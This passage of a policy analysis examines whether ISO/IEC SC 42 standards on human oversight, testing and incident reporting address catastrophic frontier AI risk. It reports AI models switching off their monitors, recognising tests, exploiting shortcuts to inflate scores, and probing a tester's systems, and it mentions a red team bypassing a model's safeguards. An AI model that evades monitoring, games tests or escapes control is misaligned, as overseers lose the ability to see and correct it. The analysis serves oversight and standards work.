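For a standard on control, an agent's motive matters less than its effect on oversight. Overseers lose the same information whether an agent turns off its monitor to deceive them or just to finish a task. An agent's answers may also be false, so a company can't rely on them to meet TS 8200's first condition.

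The specification's definitions come close to covering this case. A controller has to be authorised, and an agent that changes its own monitoring has arguably taken over control points that belong to someone else. A note adds that engagement of control "can also include a confirmation" of the transfer. If the company required a person to confirm every change to the monitoring, the agent could not make one on a routine instruction alone. But this confirmation is optional, because the note uses the word "can" and, as in the palm oil dispute, a note cannot set a requirement.

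Nothing in the public text of 42105 would require that confirmation either. A duty to appoint an overseer would not be enough, because the overseer needed the monitor that the agent turned off.

### Will models become harder to observe?

The second assumption, that people can observe a system's state, may become less reliable as models improve. The report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could get worse. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

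TS 8200 requires that a controller be able to control a system using the information it shows about its state, which can be "internal parameters or observable characteristics". An engineer can interpret a reactor's internal parameters, such as temperature and pressure. A frontier model has billions of parameters, and a developer could display them all without giving the controller any idea of what the model was about to do, so such a display should not meet the requirement. An auditor would need a way to tell whether the information was good enough, and nobody has a reliable one for frontier models.

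AISI counts audits before deployment and investigations after incidents as oversight, along with monitoring a system while it runs. Audits and investigations could partly make up for weaker monitoring. But an audit has a similar problem if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and an investigation comes after the harm.

### Are overrides and logs still worth requiring?

Standards writers could reply that overrides, logs and clear responsibility are necessary whatever makes a system fail. When an agent starts deleting files, someone needs the authority and means to stop it, and a record of what happened, whether the cause was a bug, a careless instruction or the agent's own plan. Delaying a standard until researchers understand AI motives would leave companies without these basics for years.

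The evidence supports this reply. A configuration error had made one of AISI's own tests impossible to solve. During the test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. The model did no damage and no information leaked. The alert was useful even though a mistake by the testers led to the incident.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR recommended that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work, The Decoder reports. SC 42's logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was a final draft in June 2026, can help with the records this requires. Its project on incident reports could help companies record the same facts in the same way.

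So the right response to such incidents is to add to these standards, and some additions would be fairly simple. A standard could require companies to store logs where the AI system being logged can't alter them, and to have a person approve any change to the monitoring. It could also require companies to test an override on the assumption that the system will try to avoid it, which is harder because it needs good evaluation methods. The European Code of Practice already calls for providers to treat their own models as possible insider threats. SC 42 could include the same precaution in a standard without deciding whether any particular model has hostile aims.

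## Do the testing standards require rigorous evaluation?

SC 42's testing standards do not yet require rigorous evaluation of dangerous capabilities. By June 2026, ISO and IEC had published only one of the four relevant parts of SC 42's ISO/IEC 42119 series. That part, TS 42119-2, requires developers to plan and document their tests but largely lets them choose what to test for. The parts on red teaming and generative AI could require more, but they are at an early stage.

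### What a rigorous evaluation needs

Suppose the developer in the earlier example agrees to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer should start with a threat model that covers what the attacker already knows and where they would get stuck. Evaluators could then ask two groups of people with basic laboratory training to attempt a harmless version of the difficult step, one group with the model and the other with only an internet search. The difference between the groups' results is called uplift. Without a threat model, the developer might give the model a biology exam and learn little about how much it could help an attacker.

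The result also depends on how hard the evaluators try to draw out the model's abilities. Frontier models often work through a harness, software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test in which AISI had models carry out simulated cyberattacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on what the models could do.

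The test questions should be new to the model. A model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution when the capability is dangerous. Memorisation is worse in a test of safeguards, because a filter trained on the test questions could block all of them and miss similar ones. Evaluators can also cause this problem if they adjust their prompts on the questions they use for the final score. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the EU, describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guide suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final score.

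Evaluators also have to check whether the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a situation where a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in the control samples. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure this.

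Some models cheat instead of underperforming. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded the runs in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

A good report also states how uncertain the result is. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task in 30 independent trials and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^30, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 10%. At that rate, an attacker with 20 tries would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators would need about 300 straight failures to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

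This calculation accounts only for chance. It can't correct for a weak harness, and it would be misleading if the trials were 30 rewordings of the same question, since they might all fail for the same reason.

Finally, a rigorous evaluation needs a rule, set in advance, that links results to decisions. If the rule is to add safeguards whenever the model succeeds at least once, the model with no successes in 30 trials needs none. But if the rule is to add safeguards unless the upper bound is below 5%, the same model needs them. It would have needed 59 straight failures to avoid them. Under the second rule, the developer must show that the risk is low, which is more appropriate when a mistake could kill many people. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI called for a shared standard on capability thresholds and the safeguards expected at each one.

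### What TS 42119-2 requires

SC 42 wrote TS 42119-2 with SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee on software and systems engineering. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), as the document is titled, explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a general series on software testing, to AI. The free preview covers the first half of the document and contains three requirements:

- Developers must test AI systems in accordance with 29119-2, which defines test processes.
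- They must document the tests in accordance with 29119-3.
- For risks that testing can address, they must determine appropriate ways of treating them.

The first requirement brings in a planning process in which the developer identifies and analyses risks and then designs a test strategy. The specification also defines risk much as safety standards do, so it leaves less room than ISO/IEC 23894 for treating a risk as an opportunity. If the developer in the example listed biological misuse as a risk, it would have to decide what to do about that risk and keep records of any tests it ran.

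But the developer might never list that risk. The specification suggests finding risks by examining the system's functions and components, and by using checklists, which can be based on general quality characteristics. These methods would not necessarily lead a team to think about weapons. The developer could also list the risk but not test for it, because the specification notes that the best treatment for a risk sometimes "does not include testing" and gives risk acceptance as an example.

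The tests suit ordinary products better than frontier models. Model testing checks that a model "performs acceptably within the intended context of use", and a biological attack is outside any intended context. The preview's examples of risks for this kind of testing are incorrect results and bias. Its list of common test types includes accessibility, compatibility and installation.

TS 42119-2 recognises the need to test models on unseen questions. A note to its definition of test data says that this data is separate from training data, but a note can't set a requirement. The separation is also hard to verify for a model trained on much of the internet, and the preview does not explain how to check it.

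### Part 3 is mostly about proofs and simulations

Part 3 covers verification and validation analysis, which SC 42 treats as a complement to testing. National bodies voted on a final draft between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee that October. In February 2026, SC 42 registered a second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), which was still awaiting approval in June.

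The long preview of the first version, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025), gives most space to formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a particular property. For example, engineers might want to prove that an image classifier will still recognise a dog if the picture becomes slightly darker. They express the network and the permitted changes as equations, and add the condition that the classifier gets the answer wrong. A program then searches for a solution, which would be a picture the classifier misidentifies, and if none exists, the engineers have their proof.

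This is a much stronger guarantee than 30 failed attempts, but according to the draft, even basic properties are computationally hard to verify in deep neural networks. In the biology example, the developer would also need an equation for "gives substantial help to an attacker", which nobody knows how to write.

The draft's section on simulation focuses on physical systems such as self-driving cars. Benchmarking, which is closer to how developers evaluate frontier models, has a short annex that is only informative. Another annex covers calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 90% confident should be right about 90% of the time. Calibration is useful, but readers cannot use it to judge how much to trust a test with only 30 trials.

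Part 3 gives guidance and does not prescribe a single approach, so a developer could follow it and choose a method that does not test for dangerous capabilities.

### What parts 7 and 8 could add

Red teaming is more relevant to the biology example, because red teamers start from what an attacker might do. SC 42 registered part 7, *Red teaming*, as a project in April 2025. Its scope covers identifying risks and attack vectors, planning and carrying out an assessment, and reporting the findings. It could therefore recommend a threat model and a serious attempt to elicit dangerous abilities. But it will offer "technology-agnostic guidance" for all types of AI system, so it is unlikely to cover frontier models in much detail, and developers will be free not to follow it.

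Part 8 is the more promising project because its scope includes requirements. Singapore proposed it, and in April 2026 hosted an SC 42 meeting of more than 35 national bodies to discuss it and other work. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes part 8 as a standard for benchmarking and red teaming, and the first international one of its kind for testing generative AI. ISO's catalogue gives it a narrower title, "Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI", and lists it as a technical specification, not an International Standard.

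The title matters because an AI agent can run programs, browse the internet and send files as well as turn text into text. The specification might cover the language model inside an agent, but an evaluation of that model alone could miss what it can do with tools.

The proposal for part 8, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, counts safety as part of quality. Its examples of risks are hallucination, toxicity, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data. It also mentions identifying a system's "potential for misuse", which could include help with weapons. It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes techniques such as poisoning a model's training data.

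The proposal says the specification will not set technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. This is reasonable, since the right number depends on the question. Evaluators need far more trials to rule out a 1% success rate than a 10% one. But the specification could require them to report the number of trials and the upper bound on the success rate, so that readers would not mistake 30 failed attempts for proof that a model is safe.

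The table compares the four parts with the needs above, based on the public previews, scopes and proposals. The finished or full texts may contain more.

| Need | Part 2 (published) | Part 3 (2025 draft) | Part 7 (scope) | Part 8 (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | General search for risks | Not mentioned | Risks and attack vectors | Potential for misuse, without details |
| Full effort to elicit abilities | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Possible under "methodologies" | Attacks through prompts only |
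| Unseen tests | In a note | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Checks for changed behaviour under test | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Stated uncertainty | Not mentioned | The model's own confidence | Not mentioned | Possible under "interpreting results" |
| Rule linking results to decisions | Developer chooses, and may accept the risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

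On this evidence, the series fails the third test, rigorous evaluation of capabilities. Part 8 has the best chance of changing that, because SC 42 can still add requirements to it.

Two other SC 42 projects might help. TS 25223 will contain guidance and requirements on "uncertainty quantification in AI systems", but as of June 2026 SC 42 had only registered the project. The phrase often refers to uncertainty in a model's outputs, so the document may not cover uncertainty in test results. ISO/IEC 42102, a framework for "characterizing AI system methods and capabilities", had reached the vote on a Draft International Standard. A common vocabulary for capabilities would make evaluation reports easier to compare, but the standard's title doesn't suggest that it will require developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

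### What it means for a standard to cite a benchmark

SC 42 could make its documents more concrete by referring to existing benchmarks. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops open AI benchmarks, reports that parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. (It also wrote that both parts had reached the publication stage, but part 3 had not yet done so.) Citing a benchmark as an example does not require anyone to run it or reach a particular score.

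MLCommons is also contributing to part 8 and to ISO/IEC 42003, SC 42's planned guidance on implementing 42001. It wants 42003 to show companies how to use benchmarks throughout development, not just in a final check before release. This would help with catastrophic risk because an early warning gives a developer time to add safeguards before it has promised customers a release date.

MLCommons argues that open benchmarks let a start-up or university use the same tests as a large company without paying licence fees. This is an advantage, but open questions can end up in a model's training data. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. A standard could publish the method and keep the final questions secret. NIST has taken a similar approach in a programme it launched in August 2026, which tests models on data that their developers have not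 seen, starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

### NIST's draft and the case for separate guidance

NIST is preparing its own proposal for SC 42, an early version of a standard that it calls a "zero draft" and writes using public comments. It would then give the draft to the American committee that takes part in SC 42, and that committee could propose it as a new project.

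The outline, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), describes a general framework for choosing test methods. NIST did not plan to prescribe specific methods because it thought the field was changing too fast, but it wanted evaluators to explain how accurate, generalisable and uncertain their results are. It also listed deliberate misuse among the concerns that organisations typically need to address. A standard based on the outline would probably handle uncertainty better than TS 42119-2 but leave elicitation and decision rules mostly to the developer.

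The Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked NIST to add an appendix with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. Its main reason was that test requirements are much harder to specify in advance for these models than for a narrow tool, such as one that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays.

The Forum wanted the guidance to draw on methods from frontier safety frameworks, including detailed threat models. It recommended measuring how much risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, and involving experts such as virologists with laboratory experience. It also asked NIST to distinguish models from the systems built on them, because a finished system usually has safeguards that the model lacks. The Forum's members have an interest in a standard that resembles what they already do. But they would also have to follow the guidance, so their request is some evidence that the work is practical.

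By 30 July 2026, NIST had not moved beyond the outline of the testing draft, according to NIST's page on the project, which still said that the draft would not focus on specific methods. NIST had made more progress with other documents:

- In January, it released a draft guide to benchmarks that software can grade automatically, which it describes in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.
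- Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) published a NIST report on statistical models that can measure the uncertainty in benchmark results and estimate how difficult each question is.
- In August, it released a draft of NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for designing an assessment to fit an organisation's own objectives.

These documents would help an evaluator avoid some of the mistakes described above, but none of them is the appendix that the Forum requested. The International Network's guide builds on NIST's work on benchmarks and is more specific about elicitation, but it leaves out red teaming, uplift studies, most questions specific to agents, and how to interpret results. The biologist's employer would find no instructions in it for the most informative experiment.

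### What OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose

OpenAI's playbook suggests a way for SC 42 to improve evaluations without choosing a single method. It recommends that standards require outside evaluators to disclose, where security and confidentiality allow:

- what claim the evaluation supports
- what the tasks involve
- which model, tools, harness and safeguards they tested
- how much time, money and computing they used, and how many attempts they allowed
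- how they tried to draw out the model's abilities
- how they checked for cheating, memorised answers, refusals and deliberate underperformance

Evaluators should decide what they want to claim before they design a test, because different claims need different tests. To compare two models, they should use the same setup for both, or a fixed set of setups. To find out how dangerous one model could be, they should use whatever setup makes it perform best. A test designed for comparison can therefore understate the danger. To test safeguards, evaluators should imitate the strongest credible attacker. AISI did this with GPT-5.5 by using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness for the attack. Its experts found a single method that bypassed the model's safeguards across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

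If the developer in the biology example had to disclose all this, it could not credibly claim that asking a finished chatbot a few questions was a thorough search for dangerous abilities, because readers would see that the safeguards were on and that the evaluators had made little effort to get past them.

The playbook's list still does not include confidence intervals or a rule for what happens after a bad result. The playbook also sets aside how outside evaluators should test for misalignment, so it offers little help in finding out whether a model would try to escape control. And OpenAI asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. This is sensible for a model that people will use through Codex, but an international standard should not depend on one company's product. OpenAI takes part in SC 42, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced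 AI*, so it could propose a neutral version there.

### Are common methods useful without a pass mark?

None of the 42119 documents appears likely to set a pass mark for dangerous capabilities, but common test methods would still be valuable. Suppose two developers each report that their model failed a dangerous task 30 times out of 30. One gave the model a single prompt and ten minutes, while the other gave it a week, a laboratory simulator and expert help. A shared method would show that the second result is much more reassuring. The proposal for part 8 makes a similar argument, noting that test methods are fragmented and that model developers are among those asking for consistency.

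A common method would also let governments set their own limits. Two cities can use the same standard to measure noise and still allow different levels at night. Similarly, countries that disagree about acceptable risk could accept each other's measurements.

For this reason, the third of the five tests covers only whether evaluation is rigorous, and the second covers thresholds. A specification could pass the third test without defining how much uplift is too much, but it would have to set minimum requirements for the evaluation, such as a written threat model, a version of the model without safeguards, and a stated upper bound.

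A weak common method could make matters worse. A developer could run a few easy tests, announce that it had followed ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, and leave customers thinking that its model had passed an official test. SC 42 could require a disclaimer, as it does for certificates in ISO/IEC 42006, so that every test report citing the 42119 series states which dangerous capabilities the evaluators did not test.

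## Who could write stronger standards, and would they count as international?

SC 42 could write a stronger standard for frontier AI, but a proposal made today would probably not become a standard until about 2030. Since June 2026, developers and governments have started several efforts outside SC 42 that could move faster. None of them appears to meet the WTO's test for an international standard yet, although ISO and IEC could adopt some of the results.

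### Why SC 42 has left gaps

SC 42 has plenty of members and projects. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 49 voting members, 26 observer members, more than 800 experts and 61 projects in progress. But the committee concentrates on what it calls horizontal standards, which committees in fields such as healthcare and finance can adapt to their own needs. A standard for the handful of companies that build frontier models does not fit this strategy well.

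The committee also seems to consider some frontier subjects distant. Its working groups sort their ideas into those for the next 12 months, the next 36 months, and five years or later. The group on computational methods put a "potential AGI related topic" in the last category. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Another group gave itself up to 36 months to identify possible projects on AI agents.

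SC 42 is also still catching up with older changes in AI. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 22989, their standard on AI terminology, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue showed that an amendment on generative AI had finished its draft vote but was still unpublished.

Part of the problem is the cost of taking part. ISO and IEC do not pay the experts who write standards, so their employers usually do. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) reports 41 teleconferences in about six months, or more than three every two weeks, for SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, which Filip leads. A large developer can make this part of someone's job, but a small campaign group would struggle to. Even so, the group cancelled two meetings on the robustness of neural networks because too few people had contributed.

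SC 42 knows that it needs more consumer and civil society groups. It counts a project proposed by the OECD and a work plan with the World Economic Forum as progress, but neither organisation represents consumers. It has done better at including developing countries, which now make up about a third of its members.

The need for broad agreement makes strict rules harder to pass. Many decisions are uncontroversial, and members passed the resolutions in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) unanimously unless otherwise noted. But when SC 42 asked its members whether to launch the proposal on generative AI risks, 23 said yes, 6 said no and 11 abstained, according to Filip. The vote was only on whether to hold a further vote, and the document was only for guidance.

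A Draft International Standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. The generative AI proposal would have failed under that rule if just two supporters had voted against it instead. If all 49 voting members and nobody else voted on a draft, 13 of them could block it. A standard that could stop a company from releasing a model would probably meet more resistance than this proposal for guidance did.

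Most SC 42 members other than the United States and China still have good reasons to vote for a strict standard. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Most other members therefore face risks from models they cannot easily regulate, and a strict standard would cost their own companies little. However, they also have fewer experts who could write one.

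### How long a new standard would take

If a national body proposed a standard on frontier AI in December 2026, members might approve it in March 2027, since they had about three months to vote on the generative AI proposal. After approval, SC 42 gives a project 18, 24 or 36 months, and ISO reviews a standard within five years of publication.

| Step | 18 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
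| Members approve the project | March 2027 | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Publication due | September 2028 | March 2029 | March 2030 |
| Review due | September 2033 | March 2034 | March 2035 |

The last column is the most realistic. In October 2024, Filip's group asked to extend one project from 24 months to 36 and another from 18 to 36. Members approved the project on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, in August 2023, and it was still awaiting its final vote 34 months later. A specification on explaining AI systems' decisions was due in February 2024, received a nine-month extension, and came out in September 2025.

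Even company policies, which need no international vote, can quickly become outdated. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that when OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. Little more than a year later, OpenAI had much stronger models, and researchers were worried about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The framework did not cover that danger. A standard drafted in 2027 could likewise be outdated before anyone could use it.

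SC 42 could reduce the delay by amending ISO/IEC 42001 instead of writing a new standard. The working group responsible for that standard planned to consider revising its existing standards within 36 months, and members do not have to wait for the five-year review. A sentence on catastrophic misuse, like the one on climate change in Clause 4, would be much quicker to draft than a full standard on evaluations. The added sentence would help with the first of the five tests, on looking for catastrophic hazards, but do little for the other four.

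### What the draft on incident data could do

SC 42's catalogue listed no project specifically on frontier AI in June 2026, and the committee does not appear to have announced one since. Apart from the drafts on testing and generative AI, the most relevant new project is ISO/IEC 25870, "Data elements for reporting AI system incidents". It was at stage 20.00, meaning SC 42 had registered it but not yet circulated a committee draft.

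Data elements are the pieces of information in a report, such as the date, the system involved and the harm. If companies all used the same data elements, authorities in California and Europe could combine the reports they receive and notice that two developers had the same kind of failure. At present, one company might record that an agent "exceeded its permissions" while another files a similar event under "software error".

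For catastrophic risk, a useful report would record whether the model was for internal use only, whether it evaded monitoring, and how close it came to causing serious harm. If the form has no place for near misses, regulators might learn about loss of control only after someone gets hurt.

Judging by its title, though, the standard will neither require anyone to report an incident nor set a deadline for reporting. It would therefore support the reporting half of the fifth test but not meet it. A common format would still be useful, because laws such as SB 53 already require reporting.

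### Who else is writing frontier standards?

The project most like traditional standard-setting is American. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join a project called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" (project INCITS 594202x). The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits to develop American standards by consensus, runs the project. The framework will cover the whole risk management process for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and ANSI gives biological and advanced cyber threats as examples of the risks.

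This scope is much closer to the five tests than anything in SC 42's catalogue, but INCITS has not yet shown how strict the framework will be. The Frontier Model Forum supports the project, and its executive director was due to chair a July discussion of it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers connected with the university wrote the profile that adapts ISO/IEC 23894, so the Berkeley centre on that panel has experience of adding catastrophic risks to general guidance.

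Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a more exclusive body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the companies' work on a standards body on 15 September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

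The AI companies' model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, and the law requires most brokers to join. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. They also cannot make a rival join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). Without a government behind it, the new body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective.

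OpenAI is also asking for international standards. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, calls for countries to use compatible methods to measure what models can do, manage the dangers and keep people in control, and to settle "when and how development should slow or stop". Of all these efforts, this last item comes closest to the second test, on thresholds that trigger safeguards or a halt. It is only a proposal so far, and it does not define the thresholds or choose an organisation to write them.

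Lehane thinks monitoring is the most urgent subject for industry standards. He wants developers to be required to watch for models that break the limits people set for them, and to show that their safeguards work. He also says OpenAI is working on a framework for reporting serious cases, including those involving internal models. A standard along these lines could go further toward meeting the fourth test, on loss of control, than SC 42's existing documents do.

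The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts, has a narrower job. OpenAI says Appia will turn international standards and other established frameworks into criteria that outside assessors can check. For example, Appia could translate a general duty to verify safeguards into a list of evidence for assessors to request. Such criteria could make audits more consistent. But if Appia worked only from 42001, its criteria would have the same gaps as that standard, so their coverage depends heavily on which other frameworks Appia includes.

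The British government is working on technical practices that standards bodies could use later. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from its AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that AI progress has outpaced several methods of managing risk, and that dangers now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. AISI plans to work with developers and others on new practices and controls, but does not seek to make them compulsory. The institute has tested frontier models for three years, so it can contribute experience that few national standards bodies have.

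### Which of these would count at the WTO?

To count as international, a standard must come from a body that is recognised for its work on standards and open to the relevant organisations of every WTO member. Consensus strengthens the case, but under the ruling in EC–Sardines a document can be a standard without it.

| Effort | Main subject | Stage | Who takes part | International now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
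| INCITS framework | Managing frontier AI risks | Call for participants in June 2026 | Any interested group can apply | No, national |
| Standards Authority | Testing, incidents, auditors | Planned for early 2027 | Three companies | No |
| OpenAI's proposal | Capabilities, control, when to stop | Policy proposal | Depends on who takes it up | No standard to judge |
| Appia Foundation | Criteria for assessors | Specifications to come | Founders include OpenAI | Not shown |
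| AISI programme | Safer development practices | Announced in October 2026 | AISI, industry, other governments | No, led by one government |

INCITS does well on consensus and on recognition, since ANSI accredits it. It invites interested people to take part, but it doesn't give the standards bodies of other countries, such as Brazil or Kenya, a right to join and vote. Its framework would therefore be a national standard, even if engineers around the world used it.

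The Standards Authority has the weakest claim to being international. Its founders might agree on everything, but the WTO principles also call for a process that favours no particular supplier. If a Chinese developer needed the founders' approval to join, the body would resemble the dolphin agreement in US–Tuna II, which failed to qualify as international because countries could join only by invitation.

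Appia could plausibly qualify one day if it let standards bodies from every WTO member join on equal terms, because the WTO test concerns who can join the body that writes the standards. OpenAI calls Appia's specifications open, but in software this usually means that anyone can read and use them.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guide to evaluations came out in July, is a broader forum for governments than AISI. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network is a good group for comparing methods, but it is far from open to all WTO members, and China is not in it.

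A government can copy any of these texts into its law. It would not get the presumption under Article 2.5, but it could still use the text as evidence for its policy, as Australia did with the tobacco guidelines.

### How an outside text could become an ISO/IEC standard

A national body would ordinarily propose the text as a new SC 42 project. ANSI could do this with the INCITS framework, and INCITS's AI committee already represents the United States in SC 42. Starting from the American text would save some drafting time, but other countries could rewrite any part of it.

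JTC 1 also has a fast track, in which a finished standard from a national body or an approved liaison organisation goes straight to the vote on a Draft International Standard. Through another route, outside organisations approved by JTC 1 can submit publicly available specifications (PAS). ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed PAS submitters as a category of participant at its plenary in May.

Appia may find this route easier than most new bodies would, because the Linux Foundation has used it before. In 2021, ISO and IEC published SPDX, the foundation's format for listing a program's components, as ISO/IEC 5962.

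Fast-track approval can still be slow if the text is controversial. Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted Microsoft's Office Open XML document format for fast-track approval in late 2006. National bodies rejected it in 2007 and approved a revised version in 2008, and ISO and IEC published it that November. A frontier AI standard would raise harder questions than a file format, and it would need the support of countries that had no part in writing it.

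### What might be lost on the way

A European text on "AI-enhanced nudging" shows how a draft can change when it moves to ISO and IEC. Nudging means steering people's choices without forcing them. For example, a shopping app might work out when a customer is most likely to buy. CEN and CENELEC's AI committee started the project, and SC 42 then took the lead, developing it as ISO/IEC 25029. Filip reported that the first international meetings brought difficult comments from national bodies and major changes to the draft. In June 2026, more than two years after approving the project, members were still voting on the Draft International Standard.

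SC 42 removed processes for "self-assessment or/and third-party audits" from the original scope. Filip explained that they would have violated neutrality on conformity assessment, the principle that a standard sets requirements but does not say whether the company itself, a customer or an independent auditor must check them. Filip described the change as editorial. The new scope kept requirements for designing nudges responsibly, so it still went beyond advice.

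The principle is sensible for most products, because a toaster and a heart monitor need different levels of checking, and governments can decide how much each needs. But it is a serious obstacle to meeting the fifth test, on independent checking. If the INCITS framework required outside experts to test every frontier model, ISO and IEC would probably remove that requirement. SC 42 could put rules for auditors in a separate document, as it did with ISO/IEC 42006, but a law or contract would still have to require the audit. SC 42 is also already drafting guidance for people who design certification schemes (ISO/IEC 42007).

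No ISO or IEC rule forbids thresholds, but members could still weaken them. If members could not agree on when a developer must stop, they might change "shall" to "should" or leave the decision to each company. The proposed standard could then be published under its original title without its most important requirement.

International review could also make a text stricter. Filip's report lists a need for standards with verifiable requirements that can support regulation, partly because of the EU's AI Act. European members might therefore object to an American draft that only required developers to describe their procedures. Countries that import AI might ask for better evidence than its developers would have offered.

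### Should developers write their own standards?

The best argument for involving developers is that they know things other people do not, such as what a model's training records show, how it behaves before safeguards are added, and which failures never became public. A committee without that knowledge might require a test that new models can easily detect, or ban a practice that makes them safer.

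*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), supports a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. This avoids fixing detailed rules before anyone knows which ones work, and SB 53 already takes a similar approach. The contributors' later jobs also illustrate how small the pool of experts is. Since working on the report, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services.

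The objection is that developers would decide how much danger other people must accept. A company behind its competitors has a reason to prefer a threshold its next model will not reach. Lehane himself writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" today, and he wants industry standards to complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them.

British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee go further, arguing that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. The first gap they list in British policy is the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. They also point out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company assess a model differently.

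Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, suggests a way to use developers' knowledge without leaving them in charge. Developers would first agree, through the Frontier Model Forum, on a list of precursory capabilities, the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For example, before a model could copy itself to an outside server, it would have to find one, gain access to it and move a very large file. ISO and IEC or national bodies would then turn the list into a standard with help from governments and academics. If every company tested for the same capabilities, outsiders could compare the results and get an earlier warning.

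The INCITS project resembles this plan, with the Forum in a prominent role and the process open to others. Developers are well suited to drafting this kind of list because it describes what to measure, not how much risk is acceptable. But they could bias the measurements, for instance by allowing too few attempts at a task or leaving out internal models, so independent evaluators should take part in the drafting from the start. Governments should set the thresholds, since the people at risk can vote out a government but not an AI company.

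Governments may soon have a place to negotiate those thresholds. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reported. The British MPs want a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when the United Kingdom chairs the G20 group of large economies. If the convention created a body to write technical standards, its founders would have to decide whether every WTO member could join without an invitation. If some could not, the body's standards might not count as international in a trade dispute, even if they were stricter than SC 42's.

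## Do the standards lock in weaker rules?

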